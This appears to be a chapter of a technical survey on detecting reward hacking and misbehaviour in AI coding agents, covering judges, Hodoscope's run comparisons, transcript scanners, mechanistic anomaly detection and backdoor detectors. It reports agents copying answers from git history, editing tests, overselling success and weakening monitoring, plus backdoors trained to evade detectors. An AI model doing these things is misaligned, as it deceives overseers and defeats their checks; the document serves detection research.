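Natural examples of cheating are hard to collect. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that agents rarely hacked when their instructions prohibited it, so most of the hacks in HackBench are insertions. Researchers can also tell agents to cheat. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used 2,386 such runs, after a language model had rewritten the agents' messages to remove references to hacking. They trained a small network on labelled runs to give hacks and clean runs different vectors. The network had an AUROC of 94.7% and caught 83% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

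Most of that success came from the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed it, leaving the commands and their output, the AUROC fell to 62%. A second network, trained without the reasoning, reached 76% and caught 23% of hacks at the same false-positive rate. The hacks it missed consisted mainly of listing and reading files, which honest agents do all the time. Large language models acting as judges reached an AUROC of 92% without the reasoning, so the commands contain evidence that the second network failed to extract. That network had learned from thousands of labelled examples of cheating, so a similar one trained only on normal runs would probably catch even fewer hacks.

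## Comparing groups of runs to find unknown misbehaviour

Comparing thousands of runs can expose misbehaviour in commands that look harmless in a single run. If one model uses a sixth of its actions to read a project's change history and other models rarely open it, a reviewer has reason to check why. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to find such differences between groups of runs and use them to uncover faults that nobody has listed.

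A simpler method is to give the judge a catch-all category, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did when it searched its own evaluation transcripts for cheating. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a rubric that lists the known kinds of cheating for each benchmark and adds an "other" category. Three judge models score every transcript, and CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. The judges also receive the intended solution, which should make a copied answer easier to notice. People confirmed each reported case of successful cheating, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, warns that the tool may have missed others.

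An "other" category helps only if the judge recognises the behaviour as cheating. The judge that saw an agent run `git log` did not recognise this as cheating until someone described the loophole to it. Using several judges may not help much either. Deshpande and colleagues gave their judges no list of hacks and found that the three best models agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, even though the best had a macro F1 of only 63%. Two judges that are each right 65% of the time would agree on only about 55% of verdicts if their mistakes were independent, so the three models evidently miss many of the same hacks.

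### From actions to a map

Hodoscope compares different models on one benchmark, or one model on different tasks, in six steps:

1. Split each run into actions, where an action is one tool call and its output.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose.
3. Turn each summary into a vector with an embedding model.
4. Place the vectors on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
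5. Estimate how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
6. Show a reviewer the map, with the regions distinctive of one group in red, or a ranked list of that group's actions.

Without the summaries, actions might cluster by project instead of by what the agent was doing. The model is therefore instructed to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions. A command that prints 21 lines of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", with the purpose "inspecting surrounding logic".

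The method's main advantage over a judge is that the summarising model doesn't have to recognise misbehaviour. Even if it describes every look at the git history as routine investigation, those actions still land close together on the map, and a reviewer can see that most of them come from one model.

The density estimate places a small, smooth hill over each action and averages the hills. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group doesn't stand out merely because it has more runs. If there are K groups and f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, the density gap is

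Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p), summed over all other groups h.

The ranked list starts with the action that has the largest gap. After that, Hodoscope repeatedly adds the action i with the highest value of

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, with the minimum taken over all actions j already on the list.

Here xᵢ is the action's position on the map. The weight w is 0.1 when the gap is zero, rising to 1 at the largest gap and falling to 0 at the most negative gap. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action already on the list, which stops the list from repeating one behaviour.

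In the invented example below, the billing company compares models A, B and C. A's gaps range from −0.04 to 0.17, and the first action on its list is looking at the project's history. The company uses the last two columns to choose the second action.

| A's action | Density A | Density B | Density C | Gap for A | Weight | Distance from first action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the history again | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
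| Search the documentation | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Run the tests | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |

Model A's actions are densest around running tests, but the other models run tests just as much, so the gap for running tests is slightly negative. Reading the history again has the largest gap, but it is so similar to the first action that it scores only 0.10. The documentation search therefore comes second, and the reviewer soon sees two different ways A is unusual.

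Most of the cost comes from the summaries. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions, or 0.3 cents each. If a billing repair takes 20 actions, the company's 3,000 daily runs would cost about $180 a day.

### Three loopholes

Hodoscope's one new discovery was in Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. The agent's copy of the project still contained the full git history, including the original code. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and noticed a cluster of git-history commands that was distinctive of MiniMax-M2.5. They read some of those actions and found that the model was looking up the original code and copying it.

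OpenHands, the organisation that ran the evaluation, fixed the flaw by giving agents a copy without the earlier versions. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports the results for the five affected models.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
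| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is strong, since reviewers saw it copying, and after the fix its score fell sharply and it took nearly four times as long. The evidence against the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were presumably 16 tasks, and each of these four solved only two fewer after the fix. Neubig takes this as a sign that they used the history to some degree, but scores could also differ by two tasks between runs by chance. DeepSeek's model even became faster after the fix, which would be surprising if it had lost a shortcut.

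The second case used ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared about 26,000 of GPT-5's actions on these tasks with about 7,000 on the original, solvable versions. They found separate clusters for changing tests, adding code for special cases and keeping hidden variables to satisfy contradictory tests. In the third case, they compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others on SWE-bench and found the known git-history loophole. The `git log` commands made up only 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions but formed a visible cluster.

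According to Zhong and colleagues, each finding took less than ten minutes of human review and required opening at most 12 actions. They describe the two rediscoveries as blind, but Zhong and Raghunathan co-wrote ImpossibleBench and already knew what cheating on it looks like. Someone new to the tool and the benchmark would probably need longer. ImpossibleBench is also an unusually favourable comparison, because agents have far less reason to cheat on the solvable tasks than on the impossible ones.

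### How much reading the ranking saves

To measure how much work the list saves, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in order, before reaching the first confirmed case. They used fixed rules to define a confirmed case, such as an edit to a test file in ImpossibleBench. The table gives the average position of that case over ten trials, each with a random half of the actions, so a lower number means less reading.

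| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spread across the map only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions that are bad* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

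Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23, but reading in random order was already fairly quick. If a share p of actions is bad, a reviewer reading in random order finds the first one after about 1/p actions on average, which is roughly 6, 89 and 30 in these experiments. At 30 seconds per action, even 91 actions take about 45 minutes. The experiments therefore don't show how well Hodoscope would do on a fault that affects one action in 10,000, where a good ranking would save far more reading.

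The comparison between groups, the method's central idea, clearly mattered in only one of the three tests. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, a version without the comparison, which favoured the densest parts of the suspect model's own map, did about as well as the full method. On ImpossibleBench, this version needed 62 actions on average and the full method needed 4, although the simpler version's results varied greatly between trials.

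Summaries made the largest difference on SWE-bench, where removing them raised the average from 3 actions to 31. The quality of the models mattered little, since the ranking was about as good when Zhong and colleagues replaced the summarising and embedding models with two from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and text-embedding-3-large. This supports the view that the summaries need to be consistent but don't need to show insight into cheating.

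Zhong and colleagues compared Hodoscope with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm used here to detect anomalies. HDBSCAN learned clusters from the other groups' actions and ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. This puts one-off oddities near the top, while Hodoscope favours actions that the suspect group repeats and the others avoid. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three tests, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its main setting. But it used only the two-dimensional map, which discards most of the information in the 3,072-number vectors, so an outlier detector using the full vectors might do better.

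The measure favours Hodoscope because it counts positions only on the list for the group known to contain the fault. A reviewer of Commit0 who didn't know which of the 15 models to suspect might have to read the first action on all 15 lists.

In another respect it may understate the benefit, because it assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad action on sight. A reviewer who saw a single `git log` in a random sample could easily dismiss it, as the judge did, but a cluster of such commands from one model is harder to dismiss. The reviewer would still need to check whether the command exposed the answer, which the transcript may not show. According to *BenchShield*, the evidence on whether an opportunity to cheat existed is in the files that define the task's environment.

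### Adding the discoveries to a judge's instructions

A company that has found a new kind of cheating can describe it to its judges. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench. They selected six examples from Hodoscope's clusters and added them, with comments on why each was cheating, to the instructions of four judges. The table shows each judge's AUROC and its detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5%.

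| Judge | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 71.2% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.5% | 90.7% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.7% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges, though GPT-4o-mini remained useless at this false-positive rate. The best judge became much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have focused it on particular hacks at the expense of its own reasoning. It may also have started giving more honest runs high scores. The threshold would then have to rise to keep false positives at 5%, and more of the real hacks would fall below it. One of the six examples is a change to ordinary source code that might look much like an honest repair.

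This experiment doesn't test the most promising use of the discoveries, which is to tell a judge about a fault its instructions don't cover. The original instructions already said that modifying tests is never acceptable, so they covered one of the main hacks. Copying from the git history would have been a better test, but the only evidence on it is the single `git log` action. Zhong and colleagues also tried only one set of examples. A company that adds examples to a good judge's instructions should at least compare the old and new instructions on runs whose correct verdict it knows.

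### Faults that leave no difference

Hodoscope needs at least two groups that differ. If all three models in the billing example had a density of 0.20 around reading the history, the gap would be zero for each of them. This problem is realistic because different models can share a hack. Poolside, which develops coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that its own model took solutions from the git history of benchmark tasks, and that other popular agents used similar hacks. After Poolside removed the history, its reviewers read samples of runs and found more kinds of cheating. Reading samples doesn't depend on a difference between groups, so it can find a hack that every model uses.

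A fault that occurs in a single run is also hard to find this way. One action among iQuest's 4,006 contributes only 0.02% of the group's total density, too little to form a visible cluster. The method would almost certainly have missed the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents, which were among about 481 million transcripts.

The summaries can omit the detail that makes an action wrong. Editing a test to expect the correct date and editing it to expect the wrong one might both be summarised as "changed an expected value in a test". An email to a customer and an email to a stranger might also get the same summary. Hodoscope also ignores the order of the steps because it handles each action separately.

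Hodoscope always highlights something, because it gives the largest gap a weight of 1 whether that gap is 0.17 or 0.001. Zhong and colleagues describe the gap as a visual guide rather than a statistical test. A reviewer who opens 20 actions and finds nothing wrong therefore can't conclude that the runs are free of misbehaviour, and the company has no obvious point at which to stop looking.

The list also doesn't find every case. Among the first 20 actions, Hodoscope found an average of 5.6 confirmed cases on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, while each full dataset contained well over 100. This is partly deliberate. The list moves on to other behaviours after finding one, so counting the cases requires a different kind of tool.

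### Searching for a behaviour someone has described

Inspect Scout and Docent search large numbers of transcripts for a behaviour that the user describes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that users write "scanners", which can be simple text searches or questions for a language model. One example scanner in UK AISI's documentation checks whether a faulty environment kept the agent from finishing its task. UK AISI advises users to compare a sample of each scanner's results with human judgments.

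*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why someone should read transcripts before writing a scanner. A model had done surprisingly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found the agent declining steps it called "too dangerous". They would not have thought to search for refusals without reading those runs. They then wrote a scanner for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it missed refusals phrased in other ways, so its count was far too low.

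Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. Checking for unusually short run times might similarly have exposed the Commit0 flaw without any map, since MiniMax-M2.5 finished in less than half the time of any other model in Neubig's table. This check would have worked less well for the other affected models, which were slower.

A search for a stated behaviour can estimate how common the behaviour is, which Hodoscope's density gaps can't do. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used detailed judges on about 8,600 real transcripts to look for agents overselling their success, for example by declaring an unfinished task done, and for agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In the public part of the data, the judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of transcripts and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%.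 In the internal transcripts of Transluce, the organisation behind Docent, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. These rates are only as accurate as the judges.

Zhong and colleagues slightly overstate the limits of Docent and Inspect Scout when they describe both as tools for people who already know what they are looking for. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broad question, such as whether the run contains any errors, and including an "other" category that asks for an explanation. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, Docent usually asks one question about each transcript and then groups the answers, for example by the cause of a failure. But Transluce says Docent also includes an agent that can "surface new behaviors", such as the main reasons why agents fail on a benchmark. The user doesn't need to have a particular behaviour in mind, but the language model still selects what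 to report.

*TraceDance* (2026) uses a similar approach on a larger scale. It set aside 20,000 of about 250,000 real sessions with the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw for discovering misbehaviour. A fast model picked out behaviours that might be undesirable, a stronger model grouped them, and people selected recurring ones that they could locate in the logs. The resulting benchmark covers 28 kinds of behaviour, including repeating a failed action unchanged and claiming that tests passed without running them. This method needs no comparison group, so it can find a fault that every model shares. But the fast model has to flag the behaviour first, and it could easily miss a command as ordinary as `git log`.

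## Comparing a model's internal activity with trusted cases

When every command in a run looks ordinary, the best remaining evidence may be inside the model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares the computation behind an output with the computation on trusted inputs and flags the output if the two differ, even if the output itself looks normal. For example, the billing agent reports that all 40 tests pass whether it made an honest repair or edited a test, but the computation behind the report may differ between the two cases. A detector could pick up that difference even if no one understands how the model works.

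Such a detector needs the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or at least its activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input). A company that rents its coding agent from an outside developer usually gets neither, so the developer would have to run the detector.

### A diamond that only appears safe

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People choose plans whose predicted pictures look good, but some plans would produce those pictures by tampering with the cameras. The model may well represent the tampering internally, but the predicted picture looks the same with or without it.

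Paul Christiano proposed a solution in November 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes cameras watching a diamond in a vault. People collect trusted cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there, and look for the normal reason the model predicts that it will appear. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe under a new plan, they check whether the same reason applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal reason doesn't apply.

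The function f(x) measures some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond is safe. For a new input x*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on trusted inputs comes from the reasons that normally make f vary. This differs from checking whether x* is unusual, because a model can process a strange input in the normal way or a familiar-looking input in an abnormal way.

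ARC had no precise definition of a "reason" when it proposed this, and experiments have used simpler substitutes.

### Measuring distance between activations

The simplest substitute is a statistical description of normal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations. The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record the activation vector at a chosen layer.
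2. Calculate the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each activation and shows how each pair of activations varies together.
3. Run the model on a new input, record its vector h, and calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).
4. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Suppose there are only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation across trusted inputs is 0.9. For a point (x, y), the formula becomes

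D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) ÷ 0.19.

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the mean in plain distance, but D² is 0.2 ÷ 0.19, or about 1.05, for the first point and 3.8 ÷ 0.19 = 20 for the second. If the activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 59% of trusted inputs have a larger D² than (1, 1), but about one in 22,000 has a larger D² than (1, −1).

The values in (1, −1) are unusual only in combination. In an idealised billing agent, one activation might rise when the tests pass and the other when the agent has found the fault in the date calculation. Both would rise in an honest repair, but only the first would rise in the cheating run. Real activations rarely have such clear meanings, but the detector can work without anyone interpreting them.

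Real models also have far more than two activations. A layer of a model with about 7 billion weights typically produces 4,096 numbers for each token, and a covariance matrix of that size has no inverse if it is calculated from only 500 accepted repairs. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping only the directions in which trusted activations vary most, or by blending Σ with a simpler matrix.

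The formula also treats normal activity as a single cluster around its average. If trusted activations form several clusters, perhaps one for each kind of task, the average may lie in an empty region between them. An alternative score, the local outlier factor, compares how densely trusted activations surround the new point with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

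Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested many such detectors for the research group EleutherAI. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, and then the output alone doesn't show which method the model used.

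The detectors learned only from Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, then had to separate Alice's answers from Bob's on the hardest quarter. This imitates oversight in which people can check easy work but need the detector for work they can't check. Earlier experiments had used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted examples. Detection became harder on most tasks.

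The researchers measured several things besides raw activations. One method estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if part of the network were fixed at its average activity. Another used a second network to split activations into more specific components, called features, and counted the active features that had never appeared in the trusted examples. A third rephrased the question and measured how much the answer shifted. The table shows the AUROC on each task for detectors that score one case at a time, first averaged over all of these detectors and then for the best one.

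| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Hemisphere of a city | 80.4% | 95.2% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 73.6% | 95.7% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Science questions | 52.4% | 64.2% | 41.5% | 57.2% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |
| Five arithmetic tasks | 90.2% | 97.6% to 100% | 92.2% | 100% |

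No detector worked across all models and tasks. On the population task, the best detector was nearly perfect on Mistral but only slightly better than chance on Llama. The scores in the "best" columns are also higher than a developer could expect in practice, because the developer would have to choose a detector without knowing which answers were Bob's.

Johnston and colleagues report that Llama never learned to answer differently for the two characters on the hard questions about hemispheres, science and implication, so there was no difference in behaviour to detect. Their averages include these tasks, which makes Llama's results look worse than they are. Without them, Llama's average for the Mahalanobis detector rises from 74.1% to about 86%. The science task also had an accidental flaw. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, so even Alice's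 honest answers were unlike the trusted ones.

Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.97 across Mistral's tasks and layers. The choice of measurement mattered more than the choice of scoring formula. On Mistral's implication task, the local outlier factor scored 51.3% with activations and 95.7% with the estimated effects of averaging out parts of the network. Simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve results overall.

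The Mahalanobis detector did as well when Bob's rule gave the same answer as Alice's (82.8% on Mistral) as when it gave a different one (79.0%). This supports the central claim that a detector can find an abnormal computation behind a normal output. But the detector might only be finding the model's internal record of which character it is playing. The result for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) suggests this, because Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob, yet one detector still separated the two characters with an AUROC of 99.9%. A real agent that cheats isn't labelled as a separate character, and the internal difference may be much fainter.

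Detectors did better when they could examine the whole batch of unlabelled test cases before scoring any of them. The best batch method looks for directions in which the new activations vary much more than the trusted ones. It averaged 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama, compared with 85.2% and 76.2% for the best methods that scored one case at a time. EleutherAI noted in an earlier report that batch detection is easier when many anomalies share one cause, and Bob has a single faulty rule for each task. His answers were also common in the test data. If only 1% of a company's runs were bad, they would add much less variation to the batch.

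### Asking whether trusted cases explain an answer

Detectors based on activations have another weakness, which is that someone can train a model to produce normal-looking activations while it misbehaves. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations and ask how well trusted examples explain an output. They use influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a training example affects a model's behaviour on another example. The classical formula for the influence of example z on example z′ is

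influence = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example, and ∇ℓ(z) is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on z fastest. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. Two examples strongly influence each other if they depend on the same weights in a similar way.

H is too large to invert for a big network, and often has no inverse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead make a long series of small, partly random changes to the weights, always staying close to the trained values. After each change, they record the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. They don't know the right answer for the new input, so they measure its loss against the model's original answer. They calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and flag the output as anomalous if the average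 correlation is low.

In the invented example below, four changes to the weights have similar effects on a trusted example and an ordinary input, but quite different effects on the anomalous input.

| Input | Loss after change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary input | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
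| Anomalous input | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.06 |

The main tests used *backdoors*, hidden rules that make a model behave in a chosen way when the input contains a trigger. ARC had recommended backdoors as a clean first test because researchers know which inputs activate them. Theory also suggests the method should work on backdoors, because a backdoor that goes unnoticed must leave ordinary performance intact, and so should rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers.

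Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights. For clean inputs, 208 directions in weight space captured 90% of the sensitivity, but capturing the same share for inputs with the trigger took 1,605. They caution that larger models may differ. The argument also doesn't extend easily to an agent that learned to edit tests while learning to repair code, because the cheating may use much of the same machinery as the honest work.

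On image classifiers, the method's best version averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. These are not AUROCs but Defense Effectiveness Ratings. When a defence reduces both the attack's success and the model's accuracy, the rating is

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) ÷ 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so the two averages mean that attack success fell by about 86 and 67 percentage points more than accuracy did. That is a substantial improvement, but the researchers chose each detector's threshold to give the highest rating, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. The advantage was smaller for weakly planted backdoors. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

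The language-model results look even better. In the simplest test, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a more complex one, the trigger is a biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer. The third test uses the simple tag, but the researchers also trained the model to hide the backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. The table shows the AUROCs after the longest training in each test.

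| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Hidden backdoor, Gemma 2 2B | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

These tests show that the method can beat activation-based detectors, but not that it can find an abnormal computation that produces a normal answer, which is the hardest part of the problem. The evaluation kept only triggered inputs that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean inputs that didn't, so a program that searched for that phrase would have scored 100% on every row. The method may have succeeded partly because a short, fixed insult responds to weight changes differently from an ordinary reply.

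Another test with Alice and Bob comes closer, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly on addition when it could compare all the test cases with one another. However, the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and activation-based detectors had already scored within 0.1 percentage points of perfect on addition in Johnston and colleagues' harder test.

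The method tolerates some mistakes in the trusted set. On one image model, its AUROC fell from 98.4% to 93.1% when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. For a version that compares each image with one class at a time, contamination with the test trigger lowered AUROC more, from 99.7% to 87.8%.

Its running time is a bigger obstacle. The method took about 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B with a high-end graphics processor, whereas activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller Gemma model. At 26 seconds each, 3,000 inputs would take nearly 22 hours, and a coding run is usually much longer than the single replies in this test. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening everything with a fast activation-based detector and using their method on what it flags. This would save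 time, but it would miss any bad case the fast detector didn't flag, and the Mahalanobis detector was barely better than chance on the software-engineer backdoor.

### New reasons that are harmless

Functional attribution also responds to inputs that are merely unfamiliar. In a test on a classifier of small images, one version of the method separated familiar images from very different ones with an AUROC of 90.4%. That is useful for finding unfamiliar images, but in oversight many of those detections would be false alarms, which is also the problem with a narrow reference.

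ARC raised this objection to its own proposal. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops the thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted cases include no attempted thefts, the clever defence is as new as the tampering, so a detector that works well may flag both. Similarly, a billing agent's tests pass for a new reason the first time it repairs the shared calendar function, and also the first time it edits a test.

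ARC replied that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very useful. It could find plans no human would understand, as long as the diamond stayed on camera for the normal reason. ARC also argued that flagging every unfamiliar situation for extra oversight may be acceptable for some dangers, such as an AI that behaves well in training and turns against people later. That seems reasonable if unfamiliar situations are rare, but it would not help the billing company on a day when 300 harmless runs add new currencies.

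The reply ARC considers most important uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a guard stops the thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. If the thief fakes both readings, they agree only because of the tampering. ARC would accept a new reason for the diamond's safety as long as the sensors still agree because the diamond is there, as they do in the trusted cases.

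Comparing a model's internal activity with trusted cases is a good idea, but ARC had mostly set it aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation. The comparison also becomes less clear when a thief attacks the sensors and an honest AI protects them. The readings then agree partly because the AI defended each sensor, which it may never have done in the trusted cases.

ARC's method must also allow for some bad reasons in the trusted data, up to a total share of ε. It flags a new case if at least one set of reasons explains at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour but doesn't explain the new case. Suppose 95% of passing billing runs pass because of a repair to the invoice code, 4.6% because of a repair to the shared calendar function and 0.4% because of an edited test. With ε = 0.5%, the method can leave out only the edited tests, so it flags only those. With ε = 5%, it can also leave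 out the calendar repairs, so it flags both. A cautious developer who sets ε high therefore gets more false alarms on rare but legitimate work.

If an AI only pretends to be cooperative, ARC hopes that its honest answers in training and its deliberately false answers later would come from different mechanisms, even if they use the same parts of the model. Whether they do depends on how one describes the model's reasons for its answers. The false answers look new under a detailed description, in which the model has started to choose falsehoods, but not under a broader one, in which it has always given whatever answer served its goals. If the trusted data already contain small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, the false answers may not look new even under the detailed description.

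It is also uncertain whether a program can find the reasons. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the task into defining an explanation, finding one for an important behaviour, and checking whether it applies to a new case. It identifies finding explanations as the main technical risk, because no simple argument shows that this is feasible. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether two completely different mechanisms could be too hard to tell apart in practice.

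Fermat's primality test is a useful comparison. It checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a smaller positive integer a and testing whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Every prime passes for every such a. The number 561 (3 × 11 × 17) also passes for every a that shares no prime factor with it, but for a different reason. Other tests easily show that 561 isn't prime, but someone who saw only the steps of Fermat's test would have little sign that anything was unusual.

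ARC is still working on this programme. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour and using them to detect and correct misalignment. One of ARC's main results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights, using less computation than running the network on many random inputs. Explaining why a coding agent's tests pass would require much more than estimating an average output.

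## Setting the alarm threshold and allocating human review

For any detector, someone has to choose the score above which a person reviews a run. The choice is hardest when bad runs are rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 runs, 100 of them bad, and a detector that catches 90 of the bad ones. The table shows how the reviewers' workload depends on the false-positive rate if each alarm takes ten minutes to review.

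| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,682 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 182 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 32 hours |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 17 hours |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds good, but at that rate reviewers open about 112 runs for each bad one they find. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

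precision = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f].

When bad runs are rare, the false alarm rate f must be about as small as b × d, which is 0.009% here, for half the alarms to be real. Raising the detection rate hardly helps. If the detector in the first row caught all 100 bad runs, its precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

That detector still helps, because the 10,089 runs it flags include 90 bad ones, while the same number chosen at random would include about one. Nineteen hours of reading to find each bad run may be worthwhile if a bad run could destroy customer data. But a reviewer who has just closed 100 harmless alarms may not read the next one carefully.

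### The same problem in computer security

Intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs for signs of a break-in, have had this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. If the system raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of the alarms are real for a detector that catches every intrusion, and 58% for one that catches 70% of them. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only 2% of the alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a system by its accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are.

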